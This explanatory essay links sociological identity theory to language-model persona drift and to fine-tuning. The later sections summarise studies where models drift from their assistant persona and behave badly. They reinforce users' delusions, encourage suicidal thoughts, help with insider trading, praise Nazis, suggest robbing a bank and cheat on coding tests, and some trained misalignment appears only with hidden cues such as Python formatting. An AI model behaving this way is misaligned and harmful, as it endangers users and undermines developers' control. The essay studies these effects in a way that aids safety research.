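Mitchell did not measure salience, and disruption is a poor substitute for it. A veteran who tells everyone he meets that he was in the army has a highly salient soldier identity, and this may be why civilian life feels so disconnected from his past. The study also had no measure from before the veterans left the forces, so it can't separate the effects of leaving from problems they already had. Mitchell recommends measuring disruption before, during and after the event.

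She also reviews a 2012 study of psychotherapy in which Jonathan Adler collected clients' stories before treatment and after each of twelve sessions. These repeated measurements showed that clients began to describe themselves as more in control before their mental health improved. That order makes it harder to argue that people told better stories simply because they felt better, which the study of Dutch graduates could not rule out.

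### The same place with a different meaning

Burke's identity control theory explains how an identity's meaning can change while its place in the salience hierarchy stays the same. The set of meanings a person attaches to an identity is called the identity standard. People compare this standard with how they see themselves in a situation, which depends largely on reflected appraisals, or how they believe others see them. A match feels good, while a mismatch feels bad and leads them to try to correct it by changing what they do. If the mismatch lasts despite their efforts, their standard slowly moves towards the way others see them.

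Daniel, a hypothetical new father, rates himself 8 on a scale from 0 (a provider) to 10 (a hands-on parent), but believes his relatives see him as a 4. Each month his standard (the 8) moves 5% of the way towards their view (the 4). If he works long shifts, their view never changes. If he takes parental leave, their view also moves halfway towards his standard each month.

| Months after the birth | Standard if their view stays at 4 | Standard if he can change their view |
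|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| 12 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| 24 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Daniel begins with the same mismatch in both versions, but his standard moves almost eight times as far over two years if he can't change his relatives' minds. He might be equally quick in both versions to tell strangers that he is a father. If so, a researcher who asked only about salience would find no change over the two years and no difference between the versions.

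To detect the shift, researchers ask people to rate themselves between pairs of opposites, such as "very independent" and "not at all independent". The researchers choose the pairs that best distinguish an identity from its counterpart, such as husband from wife. They then subtract a person's rating of herself from her reflected appraisal, which is how she thinks others see her. The size of the difference measures the mismatch, and its sign helps predict which way her identity will move.

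Much of the evidence comes from a panel of newly married couples in Washington State. In 1997 Burke and Alicia Cast reported on the couples' gender identities over a year in which some had their first child. After the birth, husbands saw themselves as somewhat more masculine and wives saw themselves as somewhat more feminine. Random error can't easily explain this, because it doesn't make the averages of two groups move apart. Because the panel began with newlyweds, researchers could also study many couples before pregnancy, which they can't do if they recruit pregnant women.

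The change may have come from the parents' own behaviour rather than from other people's views. A mother who feeds the baby at night and a father who takes on overtime may each draw conclusions from what they do, even if no one comments. Burke's theory allows for this too, since a person's behaviour can clash with her standard just as other people's opinions can. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need couples who shared the work equally even though their relatives expected traditional roles.

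Burke (2006) found that two identities can also shift toward each other. He compared spouses' gender identities with their identities as husbands or wives, both on a scale from masculine to feminine. If someone's gender identity was the more feminine of the two in one year, their spousal identity had become more feminine by the next, and the reverse was also true. Spousal identity and housework adjusted to each other in a similar way. People with a feminine spousal identity who did many traditionally masculine tasks did fewer of them the following year, and their spousal identity became more masculine.

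This kind of convergence is weaker evidence than Burke and Cast's result, because measurement error can produce it. If half of the variation in the measured gap between two identities is random error, a gap of one point should shrink, on average, to half a point by the next year, even if neither identity has changed. Without an estimate of the error, we can't tell how much of the convergence was real.

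The Riverside dissertation, *Identity Change*, provides more direct evidence on reflected appraisals. The meanings of students' identities moved towards how they believed others saw them, which the dissertation explains as a way to reduce the distress of a mismatch between the two.

However, each student reported both her own view of herself and what she believed others thought. A student who is starting to feel more easy-going may assume that her flatmates have noticed, and report what she thinks their opinion is before she changes her description of herself. Some analyses of married couples avoid this problem by using what the other spouse actually thinks. That has a drawback too, as Stets and Serpe point out, because people don't always voice their opinions, and those who hear them may ignore or misunderstand them.

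Results from a simulated workplace also challenge the explanation based on distress, which holds that people dislike any mismatch, even a flattering one. Participants who received more points than they expected for their work were pleased. But they may have cared little about the simulated job, and they could not dispute their scores. If people also welcome flattering mismatches outside the laboratory, a nervous new mother whose friends think her capable might accept their view, and her identity could change without distress.

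People who can't challenge others' views of them may accept those views, even unflattering ones. In a 2011 study of prisoners in southern California, Emily Asencio and Burke found that the prisoners took on other people's view of them as criminals, although the theory had led the researchers to expect resistance. The finding held after accounting for how long they had been in prison. Prisoners have little power and few ways to show that they are anything else. Daniel is in a similar position when his shifts keep him away from home.

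According to identity theory, a salient identity should be harder to change in this way, because many people usually expect the person to go on as before and she has frequent opportunities to do so. But frequent use also gives others more opportunities to respond in ways that don't match her standard, which could make the identity change faster. The Riverside dissertation, one of the few studies to examine this question, considered salience and commitment as possible influences on how much an identity's meaning changed.

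In that design, salience is a possible cause of change, whereas in Stryker's prediction it is a result of transitions. It could be both. If retirement makes the teacher identity less salient, a retired teacher will have fewer occasions to act as a teacher, and her sense of what being a teacher means may then start to move towards her neighbours' idea of it.

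## Whether long conversations change a language model's persona in the same way

A language model's persona can change over a long conversation, even though its weights stay the same. Researchers call a gradual change of this kind persona drift. Identity theory might help predict it, because the theory links the people someone spends time with to the identity she expresses.

No published study appears to have used Stryker's theory of identity salience to examine whether long conversations change a language model's persona, so any predictions about persona drift are inferences from a theory built for people. *Identity-Driven Hierarchical Role-Playing Agents* (2024) cites Stryker's paper on identity salience but is about building models that play characters. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) treats human identity as a state that a context activates, and cites a study in which models prompted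 with personas failed to track such changes of context. If that finding is general, the comparison with people may not be valid.

### Matching the terms

Suppose Maya asks a language model to play Ruth, a strict swimming coach. In Stryker's sense, Ruth would be salient if the model answered as Ruth across varied prompts, most of which have nothing to do with swimming. For a persona k and a context c, salience would be

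S(k, c) = the average, over many prompts x, of P(the reply to x enacts k, given c)

If the model answers 15 of 20 unrelated questions in Ruth's manner, S is about 0.75. A student's earlier answers may influence later ones, but researchers can avoid this with a model by asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

Interactional commitment would correspond to how much the conversation depends on the persona. If Maya calls Ruth "coach", reports her lap times and asks what to swim tomorrow, most of the conversation would stop making sense without Ruth. If she asks Ruth for help with her chemistry homework, she would lose little if the model went back to its Assistant persona. Affective commitment has no clear equivalent. Maya may grow fond of Ruth, but no one has shown that a model would become attached to Maya.

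### Four predictions

If relationships make an identity salient, a model's persona should change with what its conversation partner confirms, not with the number of turns. Ruth should become more salient after fifty messages that treat her as a coach, but not after fifty chemistry questions. *The Past, Present, and Future of an Identity Theory* describes Burke's strand of the theory as concerned with self-verification, and that strand leads to the same expectation.

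The change should also build up gradually. In the climbing example, salience kept rising for several waves after the new ties had formed.

Cues from the old setting should bring the old persona back. Maya probably acts more like a daughter when she goes home for the summer. Likewise, a model that has drifted from its Assistant persona should return to it when the user gives it a typical assistant task.

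Finally, a strongly established persona should resist change. In most models, that is the Assistant persona, which developers train into the model, while a character like Ruth comes from a few lines of instruction.

### What the user talks about

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside three models whose weights are public: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked every role the same 240 questions. While a model produces an answer, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, and did the same for answers in the default Assistant persona. They then subtracted one average from the other:

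Assistant Axis = mean activations as the Assistant − mean activations across the roles

The further a reply's activations lie along this direction, the closer the model is to its default Assistant persona. Pushing the activations the other way changed the persona, so the direction affects the persona as well as tracking it. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When its activations were pushed away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

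To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models drifted only slightly from the Assistant during coding and writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, regardless of which of three other models played the user. Length can't explain the difference, since the limit on turns was the same for every subject.

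It is less clear that confirmation explains the drift. Some users did encourage another persona. One told Qwen, "You're not just pattern matching. I can feel it", and Qwen later called that user a pioneer and dismissed the family's worries. But messages that disclosed distress also caused drift, and a user who describes her hands shaking in a pottery class isn't confirming anything about the model. She may be treating it as a confidant, which in Stryker's terms would place it in a role. But if every emotional message counts as confirmation, the prediction becomes very hard to refute.

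In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) prompted seven models to play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and continued each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. The user asked the character about itself in some dialogues and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan, in others. The models became less like their characters in both kinds of dialogue, but the change was larger when the user wanted help, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of text.

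This resembles the case of Ruth and the chemistry homework, and it fits the prediction that the number of turns alone doesn't determine the change. It provides little evidence about confirmation, because the researchers wrote or sampled the user's questions in advance and shuffled their order, so the user never reacted to anything the character said. The conversations about the character also didn't produce better results on every measure. When the researchers tested the models on questions specific to each character, such as its background or expertise, performance fell about equally in both kinds of dialogue.

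*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied models whose partners reacted to them, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Each model debated both a copy of itself and other models. When debating its copy, each model tended to end in a recognisable style of its own, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated its copy. Models paired with Claude Haiku, for example, began to comment more on the conversation itself, a habit Haiku already had.

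The conversation partner therefore affects the persona a model ends up with. But debate opponents usually dispute each other's claims, so the models were probably picking up each other's manner without any confirmation from their opponents.

Copies of one model come closer to confirming each other. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic report on conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of them, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. That would be confirmation in roughly Burke's sense, but if the model already tends to drift in that direction, both copies would do so even if neither influenced the other.

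### Early or gradual change

On average, the models in Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations moved away from the Assistant over successive turns, but the user's messages were changing too. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the most recent message rather than on where it was before. If the same were true of a student, Maya's readiness to mention swimming would depend mostly on the last person who spoke to her.

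However, the latest message also depends on the conversation that led to it. Someone who writes that they will never talk to anyone else again has usually sent several messages first. Some of the 53–77% must also come from the difference in topic between, for example, a message about code and one about grief. A clearer test is to ask the model the same question after different conversations.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, ran such a test on real coding sessions, in which a model works on a person's software for hours. At several points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" or "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?", and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another model scored the replies from 0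 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the Assistant). A model replying like the Assistant says it has no preference, while one that has drifted might choose Python.

This is close to measuring salience as defined above, since each question follows a request to set the task aside, and nothing in that request calls for a different persona. The main test used one session of 1,242 user turns and 23 models from ten organisations. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after the filler. A model's persona can therefore depend on the earlier conversation even when the latest message is the same.

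The change usually came early. Some models shifted almost as soon as the session began and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. Ding and colleagues followed one model through all 57 of their sessions and found the shift at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, after which it shrank slightly. Many of these tests gave the model a fixed length of text, which could have hidden a gradual change, but tests with the whole preceding session showed the same pattern.

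These results are evidence against the prediction of gradual change, but weaker evidence than they seem. The sessions averaged about 214 user turns, so the first checkpoint typically came after about 20 turns, which is longer than any of Lu and colleagues' conversations. A persona that took 15 turns to change would appear to have changed at once. Ethier and Deaux's study had the same weakness because its first interview took place three months after students arrived.

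The size of the average shift is also uncertain. The main judge's scores gave an average of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but scores from judges in different model families differed on whether the shift was positive or negative. The judges' scores were more consistent on which models drifted more. Measures that need no judge, such as how often hedging appears in a reply, also separated the drifted replies from the others in the main session.

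A persona that a prompt assigns seems to fade more steadily. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Judges rated the ADHD symptoms in each block of four turns on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 at the start to 7.6 after 28 turns. It dropped about 8 points between the first two ratings, then declined more slowly.

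Some of this decline may be normal in conversation. A real student might describe her lost homework in the first few minutes and then talk about something else, and the judges saw only the latest four turns. Without recordings of people with ADHD telling a friend about their day, we can't tell how much of the decline is a failure to stay in character.

### Bringing the first persona back

In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the user told Qwen to act as an information broker who helped with insider trading. Qwen's replies began far from the Assistant end of the axis. The user then asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the replies moved back to the Assistant range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests.

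The refusals are better evidence that old cues have an effect than the movement along the axis is. That movement may only reflect practical questions getting practical answers. But the request for a passport was another harmful request, so the explanations before it seem to have made the difference. This is a single conversation, though, and the user could not have made exactly the same request earlier without changing the test.

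Removing old text does not seem to be enough to reverse drift. In long coding sessions, software regularly replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Ding and colleagues compared replies before and after 169 compactions and found an average change in drift of only −0.03 points. The summary is still about the coding session and contains no particular cue to the original persona.

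Ding and colleagues also tried adding a short exchange that reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and showed it how to give a one-line command. Afterwards nearly every model scored close to the maximum, and the effect did not noticeably weaken over the periods they tested. But the reminder included the words "You don't have aesthetic preferences", and one of the test questions asked what kind of code the model found most beautiful, so the high scores partly reflect models following an instruction about how to answer. On separate tests of whether models kept to a required output format, a message with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked as well. They therefore regard the reminder as a general reset.

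Leins and colleagues found that reminders of an assigned persona slowed its decline but did not stop it. Repeating the whole description of the student reduced the rate of decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Timing the reminders by monitoring the student's symptoms worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. In the groups on a fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points in intervals without a reminder and hardly changed in intervals with one. This comparison somewhat overstates the reminders' effect because the fastest decline came before the first reminder.

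The two studies may disagree about how long a reminder lasts because Leins and colleagues deleted each reminder after one reply, while Ding and colleagues left theirs in the conversation. A reminder that stays is similar to the ongoing campus activities in which Ethier and Deaux's students found new support for their ethnic identity, whereas a deleted one is more like a single phone call from home.

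Tailored instructions worked best, reducing the rate of decline by 87%. A monitoring model gave the student feedback on which symptoms it was showing too little or too much. Because the monitoring model had the latest scores and the same list of 18 symptoms as the judges, the instructions may have improved the measured symptoms more than the portrayal as a whole.

### Which personas resist change

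As Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters faded, the models' answers became more like those the same models gave with no character assigned, rather than erratic. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers fell by 41% between the first and last rounds. This fits the prediction that an established persona outlasts a new one, since the default persona came from training and the character only from a prompt.

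Assistant training may not have created that default from nothing. Lu and colleagues also tested models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Pushing these models towards the Assistant end of the axis made them describe themselves more often in supportive roles, such as therapist or consultant. The text they had learned from apparently already contained helpful characters.

A comparison between models is less favourable to the prediction. If a strong Assistant persona resists drift, models that score high after filler text should lose least after a real session. Ding and colleagues' results for six of the models show no such pattern:

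| Model | Score after filler text | Score after the coding session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Claude Opus 4.1 looks stable, and Ding and colleagues call for an explanation of why it drifts so little when other Anthropic models drift much more. The table suggests that Opus 4.1 had little room to drift further because it already expressed preferences after the filler. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of resistance to drift, at least during coding. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, however, the same model drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

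Across the 22 models with full data, a rough calculation gives a correlation of only 0.18 between a model's score after filler and the size of its drop. Among the 16 models that scored at least 2.2 after filler, and so had room to fall, the correlation is −0.18. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Newer models also differed widely in later tests, where Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

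The same model can change little in one setting and a lot in another. Ko and Geiping calculated how far each model's final reply moved towards its debating partner's usual style, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano most, at 0.67. Yet Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest drops in the coding test. One possible reason is that the coding session came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so Haiku may have been moving towards a manner that Claude models often use.

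The debate figures probably overstate how far every model moved. The calculation starts from the model's final reply in a debate with its own copy, and final replies vary from one debate to the next. On average, this random variation looks like movement towards the partner. Such variation would not easily explain why Haiku's partners took up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

Model size may also matter, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models kept their assigned characters better than smaller ones, although the largest still lost some of them. The character descriptions were equally short for every model, so larger models may simply be better at following them. Identity theory does not predict a difference by size.

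### Other explanations for drift

Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models drift because their attention to early instructions declines. A model weighs the preceding text when it produces each word, and the opening instructions get a smaller share of that weight as the conversation grows. Luz de Araujo and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their characters faded. None of their dialogues exceeded the models' context limits, so the description was still available, but it shared the models' attention with tens of thousands of other words.

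Loss of attention to the opening instructions could explain why a character fades and why a reminder helps. It can't explain the drift in Lu and colleagues' conversations, because those models had received no opening instructions, so whatever kept them near the Assistant persona was in their weights. It also doesn't explain why therapy conversations caused more drift than coding conversations with the same number of turns.

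Models may also imitate recent text. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled passages from real sessions, and passages from unrelated ones, changed the replies about as much as the original session did, but filler text did not. If a shuffled conversation has the same effect, the change doesn't require a relationship to develop, which is evidence for imitation and against identity theory. Sessions from Claude Code caused about twice as much drift as sessions from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, when the same model answered the questions.

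But if imitation were the only influence, Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters would have persisted. By the later rounds, the recent text included dozens of the model's own replies in character, yet the model still moved towards its default. Imitation may be enough to cause small changes of manner but too weak to sustain a character against the model's training.

A third possibility is that models agree with users. Developers often train models on human ratings, which can reward replies that please the rater. Agreement could explain Qwen's replies to the user who insisted it was more than a pattern matcher. It is a weaker explanation when a model tells a programmer that it prefers Python, because the programmer has expressed no wish for it to have preferences.

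Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation about Qwen's awareness with the same user messages, but kept the model's activations within their normal range on the Assistant Axis. This time Qwen hedged and did not reinforce the user's delusions, so the change of persona seems to have contributed to its agreement in the original conversation. But the axis may also carry some information about agreement itself, in which case limiting the activations would reduce agreement directly as well as the change of persona.

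Agreement and confirmation are hard to separate, because in both cases the model moves towards what the user appears to want. One way to distinguish them is to have someone else join the conversation. A model that is only agreeing with the user should answer the newcomer in its usual persona, but if the new persona has become salient, the model should keep it for at least a few replies. Ding and colleagues didn't test this, because their questions came from the same user as the coding task.

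### Starting a new conversation

The main difference between Maya and a language model appears when the conversation ends. Maya keeps the experience of her first term wherever she goes next. If she opens a new conversation with the model, it starts without the old context, and the model returns to the Assistant persona without a cue. Ruth disappears, rather than fading, because the text that supported the persona is no longer there.

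*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes what must persist for such an identity to hold. Something in the system must make a statement like "its name is Alice" true, such as the word "Alice" in the opening instructions or in a stored note that the model receives each time. A memory feature could preserve Ruth through such a note. If the note said only that Maya likes a strict coach, the model would have a description of Ruth without the exchanges in which Maya had responded to her. It is uncertain whether that is enough to restore a persona after drift, but the small effect of compaction suggests that a summary may preserve more of a model's manner than one would expect.

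In a comment on *The Artificial Self*, an essay about AI identity, a reader suggests comparing a model's loss of context with dissociative memory loss in people. The reader also distinguishes the self as context, as weights and as persona. A person who forgets a friendship may still have a friend who expects her to call. But a model in a new conversation has only the text it receives, so other people's expectations can't affect it unless that text includes them.

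The user still has those expectations. If Maya has talked to Ruth every evening for a month, she may open the next conversation with "Hi, coach" and write in the way that led the model to play Ruth before. A user who treats the model as her only confidant may do the same without naming any character. The persona could then return each night, as an old identity does when a student goes home, although only the user remembers the relationship.

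## Whether fine-tuning reorders the personas a model enacts

Fine-tuning can make the model enact Ruth, the strict swimming coach, without a greeting from Maya. Training on several thousand of Ruth's replies would change the model's weights, and it might then answer a stranger's question about income tax in Ruth's manner. Fine-tuning is therefore a closer parallel than a long conversation to the lasting change that identity researchers look for, since a student who has reordered her identities should behave differently even with people who know nothing about her first term.

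Trained behaviour can also persist despite instructions against it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. When they then began each conversation with an instruction to refuse such requests, the model still accepted 26% of them.

But a lasting change in behaviour doesn't always mean that the personas have been reordered. Training might reorder them by leading the model to enact another persona more often across varied prompts. It might instead make the Assistant persona more reckless while leaving it the one the model enacts most often, much as a new father's idea of fatherhood can change while he mentions being a father as readily as before. Or the model might learn a habit that appears only with prompts like those in its training data, which would barely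 affect salience.

### How narrow examples can change broad behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not change in this way, nor did models trained on requests that asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

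In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters, some of them malicious, from its original training text. Fine-tuning then strengthens whichever characters make the new examples more likely. Because a malicious character also has opinions about money, medicine and history, strengthening it changes the model's answers on those subjects too.

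In symbols, if w(k) is the weight of persona k, then

P(reply) = the sum, over all personas k, of w(k) × P(reply | k)

An example raises the weight of the personas most likely to have produced it. Suppose a model has three personas, which give unrequested insecure code 2%, 40% and 80% of the time. If it updated its weights fully after each insecure example, they would change like this:

| Persona | Chance of insecure code | Starting weight | After one example | After two | After three |
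|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2% | 0.965 | 0.517 | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| Sloppy programmer | 40% | 0.025 | 0.268 | 0.371 | 0.238 |
| Saboteur | 80% | 0.010 | 0.214 | 0.593 | 0.761 |

The order reverses after two examples. The reversal would take much longer in real training, which makes small adjustments over thousands of examples. The same reasoning explains why training on flawed code did less harm when the requests were for teaching material. A helpful assistant would write flawed code for a class, so those examples do little to shift the model towards a saboteur persona.

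In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the Assistant persona as a character that developers bring out and refine from the many a model can already simulate. In the forum version, they add that they are unsure how complete this account is.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim that a model's characters form before fine-tuning. The researchers took copies of a model saved during its original training and found directions in their activations that corresponded to four traits. Even directions from early copies changed how the finished assistant behaved. However, this is evidence about single traits, and a character combines many.

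### Evidence for a new order

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation after fine-tuning was also enough to separate all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

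OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After researchers rewarded it for incorrect answers, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona instead.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found signs in four open models that harmful fine-tuning makes some personas more common in a model's replies and others less common. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to the model's identity as an assistant. Adjusting a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or reduce a misaligned model's rate of such answers almost to its original level.

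These two studies are the best evidence that fine-tuning changes the order of existing personas, but neither ranked the personas. Wang and colleagues selected features that had risen and that affected misalignment, so a comedian or coach persona could have risen just as much without appearing in their results. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. This difference suggests that several personas rose by different amounts, rather than a single villain persona becoming dominant.

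Fine-tuning may also make it harder for a model to keep its personas apart. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models play 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and rate 30 moral questions from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave an extreme rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. After fine-tuning, the ratings were also less consistent when the same character answered the same question repeatedly.

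A switch to a villain persona doesn't easily explain these results. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models' scores for care and fairness fell, but the scores of models fine-tuned on insecure code stayed high. Much of the loss of consistency came from fine-tuning in general. On average across four model families, consistency fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Training on harmful advice with gentler settings also produced much smaller changes in how far the characters' ratings differed.

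The researchers also examined how Qwen3-235B represented 1,000 characters internally. In its final layer, the differences between characters were spread over about 10% fewer directions after insecure training than before, a drop 7 percentage points larger than after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point. The researchers trained only one model of each kind. The evidence for collapse is therefore weaker in the model's internal representations than in its answers. If personas do blur together, a ranking of them becomes harder to interpret, because a reply may no longer belong clearly to one persona.

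### Changes in the Assistant's traits

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes a way to track traits rather than whole characters. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers start from a written description of a trait, such as flattery, then subtract the model's average activations in replies without the trait from those in replies with it, much as for the Assistant Axis. They can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait, or push the activations the opposite way to counteract an unwanted change from fine-tuning. On its own, a persona vector can show that flattery has increased, but not whether the Assistant has become more flattering or a more flattering character has taken its place.

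Developers also change the Assistant's traits on purpose. *Open Character Training* (2025) did so for 11 personas in each of three small open models. The researchers wrote a description of each persona, trained the model to prefer replies that fitted it, and then trained the model on text in which it reflected on itself. They aimed to change the Assistant's default character, not to make it switch between characters.

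Ordinary training data seems to change traits much less. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems and tested it for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. After small and medium amounts of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. With more training, methods that kept the model close to its original behaviour changed these traits less than other methods did. Altering the weights is therefore not enough to disturb a persona, and it also matters what the examples imply about the character who wrote them.

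### Habits tied to certain prompts

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a standard test can miss a persona that training has strengthened. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. When an opening instruction asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rates rose to 25% and 43%. With the same instruction but only 20% insecure code in the training data, they were still 22% and 31%.

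The cue can be ordinary. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that these models have learned "conditional personas". Such a persona has low salience even if it appears reliably with the right cue, like the religious identity of a student who talks about her faith only at church.

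Even without mixed data, the change depends on the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested misaligned models on 822 prompts from real users and found that a prompt's distance from the training examples, measured using the original model's activations, predicted how malicious the reply would be. Costa and Vicente point out that this relationship differs when a model is told to play an evil character, which is evidence against a general switch to an evil persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment varied across questions and that the original model's activations partly predicted where it would appear.

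Whether a habit spreads may depend on which persona learns it. Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on four habits, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, under 15 different opening instructions. For each of the 120 resulting models they calculated

narrowness = rate of the habit under the training instruction − average rate under other instructions

The further an instruction had moved the model from its default persona before training, the more the trained habit was confined to that instruction (average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models). After Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56% of replies under that instruction and 39% under other instructions.

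The researchers also tested the effect of changing the distance by first training the model to respond to a "playful mentor" instruction as it would by default, then teaching it to cheat under that instruction. The narrowness of cheating fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero, so the cheating had spread fully. These results explain how a habit can reach every persona, but a model that mentions goblins while remaining a helpful assistant has not changed the order of its personas.

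### Speakers in simulated meetings

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) compared fine-tuned and prompted personas over long conversations. They collected recordings of a court, a school board and a district council, and had three language models imitate the speakers. Some models received only a description of each speaker with sample remarks, while others were also fine-tuned on the transcripts.

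To measure drift, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise each speaker's remarks and compared its accuracy on the first and last tenths of each simulated meeting. Accuracy changed, in either direction, by an average of 0.128 for prompted speakers and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. It changed less for fine-tuned speakers in 12 of the 18 comparisons.

This is weak evidence that training makes a persona steadier. If training made no difference, fine-tuned speakers would still do better in at least 12 of 18 independent comparisons about 12% of the time. Much of the advantage came from the court, where GPT's prompted speakers became far harder to recognise. Fine-tuned speakers were not steadier on a second measure, how often a remark passed as the real speaker's. It changed by roughly 0.07 for fine-tuned speakers and 0.04 for prompted ones, calculated from the published averages.

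Fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as the simulated meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because every training example began with earlier dialogue, so the later part of a simulation looked more like the training data. The earlier dialogue may thus have acted as a cue, as Python formatting did for Dubiński and colleagues' models.

The results without instructions are clearer evidence of lasting change. Fine-tuned speakers given no opening instruction passed as the real speaker 34% of the time, about as often as prompted speakers with the full description (32%). Prompted speakers without that description passed 9% of the time. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the models much of what the description would have supplied. But every test took place in a simulated meeting, so the results don't show whether a model would adopt a school board member's persona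 in an unrelated conversation, such as one about shortbread.

### Lasting change, recovery and resistance

Maya's climbing identity faded without regular meetings, but a change in a model's weights remains in every conversation after training stops, until someone trains the model again. It therefore outlasts its cause more completely than identity theory would predict for a person. The change also will not reverse by itself, whereas the sense of ethnic belonging among the Swedish majority partly recovered within a year of leaving school.

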